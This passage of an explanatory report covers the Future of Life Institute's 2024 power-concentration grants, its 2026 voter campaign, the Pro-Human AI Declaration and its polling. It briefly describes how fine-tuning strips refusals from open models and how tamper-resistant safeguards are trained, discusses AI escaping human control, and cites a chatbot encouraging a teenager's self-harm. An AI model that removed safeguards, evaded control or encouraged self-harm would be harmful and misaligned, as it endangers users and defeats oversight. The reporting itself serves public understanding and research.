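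She also argued that power can concentrate without artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, because society was already heading that way with 2024 technology. If she is right, FLI's moratorium on superintelligence would leave most of the governmental and corporate dangers in place.

### Does loss of control belong here?

The power-concentration outcome in which no human is in charge is the same as loss of control. FLI moves directly from an AI that can run politics and the economy for its owners to one that runs them "on its own". An AI with that ability could still obey its owners, so the argument also depends on Aguirre's premise that developers don't know how to make such a system obey.

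Because FLI treats loss of control as a form of power concentration, it can warn anyone who hopes to dominate others with AI that the AI may not stay under their command. FLI has made this argument to the US government. Its recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan aim to "protect the presidency from AI loss-of-control". Under this wide definition, handing decisions to AI systems spread across many machines would not solve the problem, because people would still lose power. FLI said in its request that it would probably reject projects that transfer power to AI systems, even decentralised ones.

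That rule also shows that "concentration" is the wrong word for part of what FLI fears. If millions of competing AI systems ran the economy and none of them dominated, people would lose control even though no one had concentrated power. In all the outcomes FLI fears, most people lose power, whoever or whatever gains it.

A bigger problem is that the same research can reduce one danger and increase another. An AI that reliably obeys its owner won't take over on its own, but it would be ideal for a dictator because it would never refuse an order. An AI with firm values of its own might refuse, but by Aguirre's definition it would then be partly out of control. FLI puts both dangers under one heading, which obscures this choice. A grant for making AI more obedient could count as work against power concentration because it addresses the no-human outcome, while making the governmental outcome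 worse.

Javorsky's preferred remedy avoids some of the conflict. She wants companies to build specialised systems like AlphaFold, which could support many competing firms, and she called a race between a few companies to build a superhuman general system "the worst scenario for power concentration". Her approach is close to Aguirre's "Tool AI". It would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and it would probably make it harder for one company to dominate the field. But it would do little against a surveillance state, because facial recognition is a specialised tool. The recommendation algorithms that FLI blames for distorting public debate are also specialised tools.

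### Open-source AI as a remedy

Many people think open models are the main check on concentration of power. "Open" here usually means open-weight, which means that a company publishes the numbers that make up a trained model so anyone can download, run and adapt it. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open models as a check on concentration in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1.

The argument for open release is that if anyone can run a capable model on their own computers, its developer can't cut them off, raise the price or decide what they may ask. A government has more trouble suppressing a file that thousands of people hold than a service run by one company. Universities and small firms can also build on the model without asking permission. If this argument is right, restrictions on open release would protect the monopolies that FLI fears.

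FLI called this remedy insufficient. In its request, it pointed out that today's leading technology companies became enormously powerful even though most core technology products had open-source alternatives. It added that openness still tends to benefit whoever has the most resources. FLI thought open source might make some companies less dependent on others but wouldn't give the general public much power.

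Javorsky called the idea that open source solves the problem "power washing". She recommended a paper by Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, which argues that even radical forms of openness wouldn't meaningfully reduce concentration. She gave several reasons of her own:

- Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so small groups can't build their own and will always lag behind.
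- Outside developers improve a free model at no charge, and the company that released it can put their improvements into its products.
- Once a model is in circulation, it is harder to prove who is liable for harm.
- A strong free model pressures other companies to move faster and cut corners.

She also thought Meta had a commercial motive, based on a strategy economists call commoditising the complement. A carmaker, for example, gains from cheap petrol because it makes cars more attractive. Google used the same strategy when it gave away the Android operating system, which made phones cheaper and put pressure on Apple. Meta earns money from products such as Facebook and Instagram, so giving away a model costs it little and hurts rivals that sell access to theirs.

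Javorsky accepted that Meta's motive doesn't make the model less useful to the people who download it. She said open models had been extremely helpful to academics, including AI safety researchers, and that most AI should be open as long as it is safe. But the motive affects how long the check lasts, because a company that releases models for commercial reasons can stop when those reasons change.

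FLI's historical argument is weaker than it looks, because the growth of big technology companies despite open source shows that open source wasn't enough, but not how much more powerful they would have become without it. Javorsky's cost argument has held up only in part. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, so a newcomer could get close to the leaders. But DeepSeek was a well-funded company with thousands of advanced chips, not a community project.

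The disagreement depends largely on where AI companies' power comes from. Open weights directly reduce power that comes from having a model no one else has, but they leave most of it intact if it comes from data centres, user data and a billion existing customers. Running a model for millions of people takes a lot of hardware even when the model itself is free, so FLI is probably right that openness isn't enough. This doesn't justify restricting open models, because they can still be an important check on companies' power.

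The case for restrictions relies on safety instead. A company can withdraw a dangerous service but can't recall a file, and anyone who has it can strip out its safeguards. FLI built this concern into the rules for applicants. It said that five kinds of proposal would probably not be compelling:

- Those that dismiss the rapid growth of AI capabilities, the need for advanced AI to be safe, or technical facts such as how easily people can get round a model's safeguards.
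- Those that equate "democratization" with making particular AI capabilities widely available.
- Those that only reinforce existing measures against concentration.
- Those likely to transfer power to AI systems.
- Those that don't focus on AI as a cause of the problem or a source of solutions.

A funder can reasonably refuse to pay for work that it thinks makes the world more dangerous, but FLI's refusal discouraged applicants who believe that wide availability is itself the answer to concentration. FLI did suggest studying when open source has reduced concentration and when it has increased it. Someone who thought open source usually helps could still have applied if they took the safety objections seriously.

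### The case that safety rules concentrate power

Critics also argue that the rules FLI wants would cause the concentration of power it warns about. An audit or a safety case costs a small developer almost as much as a large one. If compliance cost $2 million, it would add 20% to a $10 million training project but only 0.2% to a $1 billion one. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, and critics suspected him of trying to shut out competitors.

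The argument applies to governments too. Under Aguirre's plan for licensed chips, whoever controlled the licences could switch off much of the world's advanced computing. They could use that power to stop a reckless company, but also to silence a dissident newspaper that relied on AI or to disadvantage a rival country.

FLI responds to the cost argument mainly by saying that its strictest rules would apply only to the most powerful systems. Javorsky proposed limiting how much computing power any one organisation may use, which would restrict the largest companies most. She also called for antitrust enforcement and for strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. Liability costs grow with the harm done, so they burden a small, safe developer less than a fixed fee would.

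Javorsky compared AI regulation to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before the FDA set standards, customers couldn't tell useful medicines from toxic ones. Once every product had to meet a standard, companies had a reason to compete on safety. The FDA is a good example of regulation that helps the public, but not of regulation that spreads power, because drug trials have become so expensive that small companies often sell a promising drug to a large one instead of bringing it to market themselves. Javorsky admitted that the modern FDA has many problems.

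FLI can also cite Meta's opposition to AI regulation, since a company that expected to profit from the rules wouldn't pay to stop them. FLI's newsletter of August 1, 2024, *New $4 million grants program!*, drew attention to a report in the publication Transformer about Meta's expensive advertising against regulation. But Meta's opposition is weak evidence about how the rules would affect the industry as a whole, because Meta had built its strategy on releasing models openly and so had more to lose than competitors that kept theirs closed.

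The replies do less to answer the worry about government power. Aguirre's scheme would limit surveillance, because it would mostly measure where chips are and how much computing they do, not what people use it for. But it wouldn't remove the licence or the switch. Javorsky suggested that countries could develop "public AI" in a national project, perhaps in government laboratories with high safety standards. That would move power from companies to a government, which FLI also warns about. It would be an improvement only if courts, parliaments or citizens could restrain the people running the project.

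### The programme and its 13 awards

FLI was already inviting applications when Javorsky's podcast episode came out in July 2024. The first round of review would start on July 30 and the second after the deadline, which Northwestern University listed as September 15 in a notice to its researchers. FLI later moved the deadline to October 31.

Universities and other non-profits in any country could apply for funding for projects of up to three years. FLI expected to award $1 million to $4 million in total, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $500,000. Outside experts would review the proposals in confidence, and a panel would rank them and adjust their budgets. FLI would pay in yearly installments, only after interim reports. It said it might pay directly or through a donor-advised fund, so some of the awards may not appear as grants in FLI's own accounts.

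This was a large step up for the Futures programme. That summer it had also awarded $15,000 each to 16 projects on AI and development goals and on the design of global AI institutions, for a total of $240,000. The smallest known grant for power concentration was more than five times as large as each of those awards.

FLI made 13 awards. The table covers nine projects. The sums come from individual grant records that FLI published in July 2025, such as *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) and *CalMatters* (2025).

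| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Main outcome addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined | $1,661,750 | Prototype that lets data owners keep and charge for their data | Corporate monopoly |
| CalMatters and The Markup | $350,000 | Investigations and data on who controls AI, including lobbying and campaign money | Corporate monopoly |
| Peace Research and Education Program (probable match) | $350,000 | Review of laws and programmes on AI mass surveillance | Surveillance state |
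| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | $315,975 | Articles on AI developers' influence in politics, information and the military | Corporate monopoly |
| Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI | $242,981 | Framework for weighing national security in AI antitrust cases | Corporate monopoly |
| Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative | $157,565 | Index of how AI helps authoritarian rule | Surveillance state |
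| Formation Research | $80,300 | Forecasts and tests for permanent "lock-in" of power | Any of the three |
| Center for AI Safety | Share of the remainder | Call for research on safeguards for open models | Corporate monopoly, indirectly |
| Mila | Share of the remainder | Simulations to test defences against AI manipulation | Surveillance state and corporate monopoly |

The match for the surveillance review is inferred from the recipient's field, because FLI listed the award in *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025) without describing the project.

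The seven awards with known amounts total $3,158,571. If FLI stayed within its $4 million limit, the other six, including those to the Center for AI Safety and Mila, total at most $841,429, or about $140,000 each on average.

About 81% of the known money went to projects mainly about corporate power, 16% to projects mainly about governments, and 3% to Formation Research. Without OpenMined's grant, the corporate share falls to 61%.

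None of the nine projects is mainly about AI systems with no human in charge. The closest is an $80,300 award, recorded in FLI's *Formation Research* (2025), for work on lock-in, meaning a power structure that becomes fixed for a very long time. The project would forecast how likely different kinds of lock-in are and build a test of whether AI systems contribute to them, but there are no past cases of AI-driven lock-in to check a forecast against. FLI funds research on loss of control elsewhere, so it had less need to do so here. Judging by the awards, the programme was about people using AI to gain power, which is what "power concentration" would ordinarily suggest.

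The projects on governments divide much as the Oxford paper divides the subject. The mass-surveillance review, which concerns states that collect information, draws on studies of terrorism, security and emergency powers. These are relevant because governments often introduce surveillance during an emergency and keep it afterwards. The authoritarianism index, recorded in FLI's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025), covers mature democracies as well as dictatorships.

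Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, works on control over the information that people receive. Its researchers would build simulated social settings, such as online discussion before an election, and use them to test defences against manipulation. According to a paper on Mila's page for Maximilian Puelma Touzel, a former researcher there, language models playing people in such simulations change their behaviour substantially when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. A defence might therefore work in the simulation only because of how the prompt was worded.

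The antitrust project, recorded in FLI's *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025), addresses the argument large AI companies can make against a break-up that the United States needs them at full size to compete with China. US agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice have little guidance on how much weight to give such claims. A good framework would help them tell a real security concern from an excuse, but a poor one could make the excuse easier to use.

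FLI had said it wanted new approaches, not projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms". Antitrust and investigative journalism are old mechanisms, though these projects apply them to AI. Some of the newer ideas in the request are missing from the nine projects. None builds public AI or designs an assistant loyal to its user, two of the examples Javorsky gave on the podcast. None studies the record of open source either, so these projects don't test FLI's main factual claim about it. The other four awards may fill some of these gaps.

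### OpenMined's system for data owners

FLI's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) lists a grant of $1,661,750 with Andrew Trask as the lead investigator, which confirms the $1.66 million figure in grant databases. The grant is more than three times the top of the range FLI had expected for one project and over 40% of the programme's maximum budget.

AI companies need text, images and other data from millions of sources. A company usually copies a source's material once and trains on it, which leaves the owner little to bargain with. News organisations, research institutions and other owners have responded by suing or restricting access. FLI is concerned that these owners get little or no compensation while AI companies build valuations of billions of dollars on their data.

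OpenMined proposed a federated system, in which data stay with their owners and AI systems send queries to those owners. A newspaper, for example, would keep its archive on its own servers. When someone asked an AI assistant about a past election, the assistant would send a query to the newspaper. The newspaper's own system would search the archive, and the newspaper would decide whether to answer and on what terms. It would then be paid for the query.

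This would shift power toward owners, because an owner who answers queries can refuse the next one instead of giving up control by selling a copy. If enough owners joined, an AI company would depend on their continued consent.

The system wouldn't make AI companies give up the huge amounts of copied data they already hold, though. They also have little reason to pay for queries unless courts, laws or technical barriers stop them from copying, so the system depends on the lawsuits and restrictions it is meant to improve on. Answers also reveal data. If each query exposed one article and cost one cent, an AI company could buy a newspaper's archive of a million articles for $10,000. Owners would need to charge more, keep answers short or limit each customer's queries.

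Even a successful system might not spread power widely. Large publishers and scientific databases have the most valuable data, so they would earn the most, while someone with a small blog might earn almost nothing. OpenMined's project is therefore better suited to keeping a few AI companies from dominating other businesses than to addressing FLI's wider worry about ordinary people losing influence.

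### Tamper-resistant open models

The Center for AI Safety's grant bears directly on the dispute over open source. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples. A modest amount of fine-tuning can remove the refusals while leaving the model's abilities intact. In its description of the project, FLI accepts that open models could widen access to AI but warns about this kind of misuse.

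A tamper-resistant safeguard would survive fine-tuning, or at least make its removal expensive. One way to build it is to repeatedly simulate, during training, someone fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. The developer measures how much of the harmful ability comes back and adjusts the model so that the attack works less well. The developer must also check that the model is still good at harmless tasks. The safeguard would be strong enough if removing it cost as much as training a new model from scratch, because an attacker would then gain nothing by starting with the open one.

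If the technique worked, FLI could support much more openness without giving up its safety concerns. But it is hard to show that it works, because a safeguard that survives every attack its developers tried may fail against one they didn't think of. Buterin considers such built-in safeguards fragile. The technique would also need wide adoption, since an attacker could otherwise choose an equally capable model without the protection.

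Tamper-resistant safeguards have another drawback that matters for power concentration. People value open models partly because they can change them, and these safeguards would limit those changes by keeping the original developer's rules in every copy. That may be acceptable for a rule against helping with biological weapons, but the same technique could enforce a company's commercial interests or a government's censorship.

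FLI's grant was for the Center to write its own request for proposals, building on its earlier work, and invite other researchers to apply, rather than do all this research itself. The budget suggests that FLI's contribution was modest. The AI Safety Fund (AISF) has also called for tamper-resistant models, with safeguards against biological misuse. It planned eight to ten projects on biosecurity and cybersecurity at $350,000 to $600,000 each, or $2.8 million to $6 million altogether. The $841,429 that may have been left for all six FLI awards would pay for only one or two projects of that size.

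### Results and renewal

The clearest public result so far is *The AI Power Trip*, a year-long series in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine known for its Doomsday Clock. The series, announced in October 2025 and supported by FLI, is about how AI developers are gaining control over government, information, energy and the military. FLI's description of the grant didn't mention energy, so the magazine seems to have widened the subject.

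FLI's public records describe plans for the OpenMined and Center for AI Safety projects, but no results. In November 2026, more than a year after the awards, FLI's programme page still described all nine projects in the future tense. The projects could run for three years, so this isn't a sign of failure, but there is no published basis yet for judging whether FLI's largest award on power concentration was worth the money.

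FLI doesn't appear to have renewed the programme. The same page lists it as "Funds allocated" and shows no second round. FLI's other call, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, offered up to $5 million, but for educating and organising particular groups and the general public. Recipients in FLI's *2025 Grants* include the Foresight Institute, which supports science and technology through grants and fellowships, and HITRECORD, which makes film and television projects about AI.

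FLI has continued to work on AI-driven power concentration. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 has clauses on power, and FLI has made at least one large grant on a closely related topic. According to FLI's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026), the bureau received $487,000 for an investigation that covers the relationship between large technology companies and governments. This is more than either journalism grant in the original programme.

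The journalism grants raise a question about independence, because FLI campaigns against some of the companies that the reporters investigate. FLI stated in its 2026 record that it has no editorial control over the bureau's reporting, but the 2025 records for the Bulletin and CalMatters don't include such a statement. One would have been useful there too, because without it a company criticised in one of those articles could point to the funder instead of answering the criticism.

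## Why do FLI's mass campaigns put children, jobs and human control together?

FLI's grants on power concentration mostly funded work for specialist readers, but in February 2026 it began advertising to American voters on television and online. The advertisements were about children and work, and FLI followed them with a declaration of principles, a partnership with the state of Florida and a conference in Washington. It connects these subjects to human control by arguing that AI companies want to replace people in all of them. Combining them is also tactical, because the public worries more about jobs and relationships than about superintelligence.

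### "Protect What's Human"

The advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", started on February 9 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI planned to spend up to $8 million, beginning with a six- or seven-figure sum in each state, according to a press release by Hardin (2026), *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. That upper limit is more than the $5.8 million FLI spent on all marketing and communications in 2025. The local news site Cardinal & Pine reported that North Carolina's share was $1.2 million.

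All five states were due to elect a senator that November. FLI presented the campaign as a response to political action committees, groups that raise money to influence elections. Technology companies were using these committees to back opponents of regulation. Buterin has publicly worried about FLI's move towards political spending.

Two 60-second advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", showed children riding bikes and playing guitar, farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, and parents talking to their children. Combs quoted the narration in *'Protect what's human'*. In one, which must be "Wisdom", the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with friends, teachers and first dates, and whether children will be able to think for themselves. In "Hands", the narrator says that tools never replaced the people who held them and that a machine can't take pride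 in a day's work. "Hands" ends with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

The narration that reporters quoted doesn't mention superintelligence, weapons or AI that people can't stop. Aguirre raised some of these concerns himself in interviews. He told Cardinal & Pine that companies were aiming to replace people as workers, companions, therapists and lovers, and in the same interview warned of risks to "the human race as a whole". He thought there was "a year or two" left to act.

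### A declaration from New Orleans

In January about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, not knowing until they arrived who else would be there. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays reporting by The Verge, dates the meeting to early January, but FLI's copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives January 26 to 28. FLI deliberately left out the technology industry. Javorsky said companies had had too much influence over earlier discussions, such as the 2017 Asilomar conference.

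FLI published the declaration on March 4. Its 33 clauses fall under five headings, which cover human control of AI, concentrated power, family life and childhood, personal freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. They include a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal penalties for some executives. One clause repeats the demand of FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence almost word for word.

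The declaration's section on human control also follows Aguirre closely. One clause covers people's capacity to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI, and another covers an off switch. Together they include all five abilities in his definition of meaningful human control.

FLI's press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters who rarely sign anything together. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America joined the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Individual supporters included Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader, Susan Rice and Yoshua Bengio. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now shows totals of 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The organisation total may be a little high, because the published list includes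 some organisations twice. The list also includes FLI, its affiliate the Windfall Trust, and OpenMined, which received FLI's largest power-concentration grant.

These people agreed to less than the list suggests. In FLI's copy, they "agree with the spirit" of the principles. FLI alone signed the preamble, which describes a "race to replace" people. Project Liberty Institute added a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led AI at Microsoft, also signed, although FLI had kept the industry out of the meeting.

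### Which dangers the campaigns cover

The table sorts the 33 clauses by the danger each mainly addresses and compares them with the advertisements' narration.

| Subject | Clauses | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6 | Absent |
| Power concentration | 8 | Almost absent ("we should have a say") |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | Absent |
| Harm to children | 2 | Main theme of "Wisdom" |
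| Jobs | 0 | Main theme of "Hands" |
| Other harms to users, such as addiction, deception and loss of privacy | 9 | Friendship and creativity, in "Wisdom" |
| General duties of companies, such as liability | 6 | A call to regulate AI |
| Anything else | 2 | Absent |

Some of these choices are debatable. The count for power concentration includes clauses on individual liberty and on keeping AI free of "authoritarian interests", because FLI's definition covers surveillance states. Without those clauses, the count falls to six. The clause on criminal penalties covers systems aimed at children as well as catastrophic harm, so it could move to the children's row.

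Loss of control is the most prominent of FLI's three main dangers in the declaration, which devotes its first heading and nearly every clause under that heading to the subject. The advertisements present a milder version, in which people lose their place to machines because companies sell replacements, not because the machines escape.

FLI's concern about power concentration has also shifted towards companies. In its 2024 request for proposals, FLI worried as much about tyrannical governments, but most of the clauses on power are now about corporate issues such as monopolies, bailouts and influence over regulators. This suits a coalition whose left and right distrust different governments but both dislike Silicon Valley.

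The campaign leaves out autonomous weapons. Its only clause on weapons forbids AI designed to control weapons of mass destruction, which would not cover an armed drone that picks its own targets unless one accepts FLI's argument that swarms count as weapons of mass destruction. The omission is odd, because the campaign is aimed at American voters and the United States has been one of the main opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons. FLI may have feared losing conservative supporters who favour a strong military. It still works for a treaty, but with diplomats rather than voters.

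More surprisingly, no clause is mainly about jobs. Work comes up in the preamble and in a clause requiring democratic support for major changes to society. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, supported the declaration but published a supplement to fill the gap, asking for stronger collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a say for workers in how companies develop the technology.

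### Florida, the Assembly and the midterms

On March 9, FLI announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it to address harm from AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. Hardin's release links to the announcement, which promises a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm. Neither measure controls what companies build, but counsellors can help people whom chatbots have already hurt, and the reports could supply evidence for a stricter law.

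FLI brought the coalition to Washington on September 15 for a day-long Pro-Human Assembly. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, reported beforehand that Bannon would appear with Senator Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. The partners' concerns differed widely in their speeches. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for a ban on AI systems "too powerful for humans to control". Chip Roy, a Republican from the neighbouring district, spoke about unemployment and the dignity of work, and said technology is people's tool because God gave them dominion over the planet. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) quoted both.

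After the midterm elections, FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman (2026), claimed in *The pro-human movement is winning* that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had chosen candidates who ran on regulating AI and punished some who took Silicon Valley's money. He accused AI companies of offering "companions for children, replacement for workers" and of forcing data centres on communities, but didn't mention superintelligence. His statement is better evidence of what FLI thought would appeal to the public than of AI deciding any race, because he named no races and people vote on many issues at once.

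### The "MisAnthropic" statement

FLI's message was quite different two weeks later. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which doesn't mention children or jobs. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could "concentrate power and escape human control". It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that would serve its own interests.

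FLI supported the statement but didn't lead it. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that it had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed. The Center's own press release of November 18, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, had described it only as joining the signatories, but the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center. Three FLI leaders signed: Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, who runs its government affairs. FLI publicised the statement the same day in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, and quoted a line about curbing the company's "political influence" that isn't in the final text and probably came from an earlier draft.

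Tegmark said that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces", warning in public that AI could cause human extinction while speeding up its self-improvement in private. FLI's evidence supports the charge of inconsistency better than that of secrecy. It cited a leaked 2023 presentation to investors, but also things Anthropic had published, such as its claim to be delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share sale that Claude writes over 90% of its code. FLI also correctly pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate.

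The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, was an early investor in Anthropic. He isn't among the signatories named on the statement's website. FLI's chair and chief executive both signed, so this doesn't show that FLI went easy on Anthropic, but his investment is an awkward link that FLI's rules on corporate donations don't cover.

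The difference between this statement and the television campaign reflects their different audiences. FLI's leaders talked to scientists, investors and journalists about losing control of AI, and to voters about childhood and work.

### One argument or three?

Aguirre argues for treating the subjects together because he thinks AGI could do a worker's whole job and would also be hard to control, so the same technology would threaten both jobs and human control. Tegmark made the same connection when he presented the declaration. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job".

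Harm to children is harder to connect to loss of human control, because a chatbot can encourage a lonely teenager to harm himself without being autonomous or more intelligent than a person. Megan Garcia, who supported the advertising campaign, sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the parties later settled. The chatbot in her case was far less capable than the systems FLI expects people to lose control of.

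FLI wants outsiders to have the power to block the release of AI systems, for the sake of children's safety as well as to control superintelligence. In his interview with Cardinal & Pine, Aguirre compared AI to medicines. A drug company has to test whether a product makes people suicidal, and a regulator can refuse to approve it, but an AI company can release a system to several hundred million people without any outsider having the power to stop it.

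Tegmark expects child-safety rules to lead to broader controls on AI. In an interview relayed by the news site AIChief, he predicted that once a law required testing, people would want to "add a few other requirements". Officials might check whether a system could help terrorists make biological weapons, and then whether a superintelligence could overthrow the government. A child-safety law would thus create an agency whose job later laws would expand.

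This could work, because an agency with the power to block a product is hard to create but easier to expand, and companies that already submit chatbots for testing couldn't claim that testing is impossible. But the testing skills don't carry over. A test for suicidal thoughts measures how users react to a chatbot, while a test for loss of control has to find out what a system would do when it no longer expects anyone to stop it, and researchers don't have a reliable way to do that. Lawmakers might also pass a chatbot law and consider the subject closed.

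FLI's other reason is that worry about human extinction doesn't motivate many people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. "Protect What's Human" leads with those two higher-ranked concerns. Aguirre also co-founded the separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has a programme that develops campaigns on messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

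### What the poll measured

FLI's evidence of popular support is its own online survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on February 19 and 20, 2026. By then the advertisements were running and the New Orleans meeting was over, so the survey tested a message FLI had already settled on and can't explain why FLI chose its themes.

FLI's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 points for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference presumably comes from weighting, since FLI adjusted the sample for gender, race, education, age, past vote and performance on attention checks, which included questions about made-up politicians. The survey is about as precise as a random sample of 435 people, which is enough to tell 80% from 10% but less adequate for comparing small groups.

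In the main questions, people chose between two opposing statements. FLI's report summarises them as follows.

| Subject | Statement FLI favours | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall direction | AI serves people and doesn't replace them, humans stay in charge, children and privacy have protection, companies answer for harm | AI moves fast, without heavy rules, and markets decide what works | 80% to 10% |
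| Human control | People decide what to delegate and can stop AI when needed | AI gets more independence, for speed and scale | 77% to 11% |
| Power | No monopolies, and broad sharing of benefits | Concentration is natural, and policy shouldn't punish size | 69% to 16% |
| Children and relationships | AI shouldn't replace meaningful relationships, and children need extra protection | AI can be a tutor, coach or companion if users want | 73% to 15% |
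| Accountability | Companies are responsible for harms, under clear safety standards | Companies answer only for real negligence and fraud, with light oversight | 72% to 15% |

The wording favours FLI, most of all in the question about overall direction. The favoured statement there is a list of popular things, and someone who cares only about children's safety has to accept the rest of the list to support it. It lists no costs, and the alternative, as FLI summarises it, lists hardly any benefits. The alternative could have mentioned cheaper goods, new medical treatments or staying ahead of China, which is the Trump administration's main argument against regulation. People who want both fast progress and strict liability had no statement to choose.

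The question about relationships is fairer, because a parent might want a tutor or coach. FLI's side still won by 58 points, so loaded wording probably doesn't account for the whole result. A better test would include a trade-off, such as whether people would accept a delay of several years in new medicines in return for proof that superintelligence is safe. Aguirre accepts that his plan would delay cures, so FLI could ask this without conceding anything new.

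FLI also asked whether people agreed with individual principles. Surveys of this kind tend to produce high agreement, since few people will object to an off switch for a powerful machine. FLI reported in its press release that the most popular principle, with 83% support, was that humanity must remain in control of AI. In its full report, however, 83% is the score for the off switch and for honesty about what AI can do, and the highest score, 85%, is for people's authority to understand and override AI. The two-sided question on human control scored 77%. The mistake makes little difference to FLI's case, but the 83% figure isn't a reliable measure of how many people put control first.

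The poll and the Seismic Foundation's research don't contradict each other, because someone can agree that humanity should keep control of AI and still put loss of control last in a ranking of dangers. FLI's report calls the poll a "clear mandate" for politicians, but politicians need to know which issues would change people's votes, and the poll's questions don't measure that.

### Paying people to carry the message

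FLI began paying to organise particular groups a year before the advertisements. Its engagement programme offered up to $5 million in grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and the first deadline was February 4, 2025. In its call for applications, FLI argued that many lawmakers understood the risks but felt little pressure to act because they didn't believe voters were worried. It preferred applicants who employed experienced organisers, and would consider funding large protests.

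The programme funded 14 projects. Four organise people around work. Two of these involve trade unions, including IG Metall and Ver.di in Germany, one involves students and workers in fields that AI is disrupting, and one is a summit on what AI means for artists. Another, "Building Parent Power for AI Safety", investigates how children use AI and pushes for laws. Two others reach religious communities. In one, the Institute for Security and Technology works with the group AI and Faith on educational materials, and the other maps how Buddhists might become involved in AI safety. At the programme's usual grant size, the two religious projects would together cost between $200,000 and $1 million.

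FLI is more open about loss of control here than in its television campaign. Three of the 14 projects are directly about superhuman or very powerful AI, and one of them is campaigning for an international moratorium on scaling up AI. Another project brings together the United States, China and the European Union to discuss military AI, and is the only one close to autonomous weapons. The remaining three cover the political power of big technology companies, corporate accountability and a policy framework written by young people. If FLI spent the whole $5 million, the average project received about $357,000.

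FLI also pays people who make videos and other online content. Its digital media accelerator has supported 30 projects since 2025, Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer. FLI plans to spend $100,000 a month on the accelerator, or $1.2 million a year, the same amount as on its advertising in North Carolina. An organization can reach many more viewers by paying established creators than by starting its own channel. ControlAI, a British non-profit with similar aims, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber.

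### The case against the coalition

The loudest critics say FLI and its allies are frightening people without good reason. Trump called warnings about AI part of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" during the week of the Assembly. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

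That criticism applies to Aguirre's forecasts but not to most of what FLI tells voters. Children have come to harm after using chatbots, and companies sell AI as a way to employ fewer people. When critics call the campaign "anti-tech", FLI answers that it "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human". This is a slogan, but the declaration does support AI tools that people can control. Critics who use the label also overlook that the public was uneasy about AI before FLI bought any advertising.

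A different accusation is that safety rules would protect established companies. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, compared calls for regulation to AT&T's call for regulation in 1913, which led to a 70-year monopoly. He was criticizing companies that support guardrails. The accusation fits FLI poorly, since FLI takes no money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and three of its leaders signed a statement accusing Anthropic of the same thing. But even with FLI's good intentions, a badly written rule could still protect established companies.

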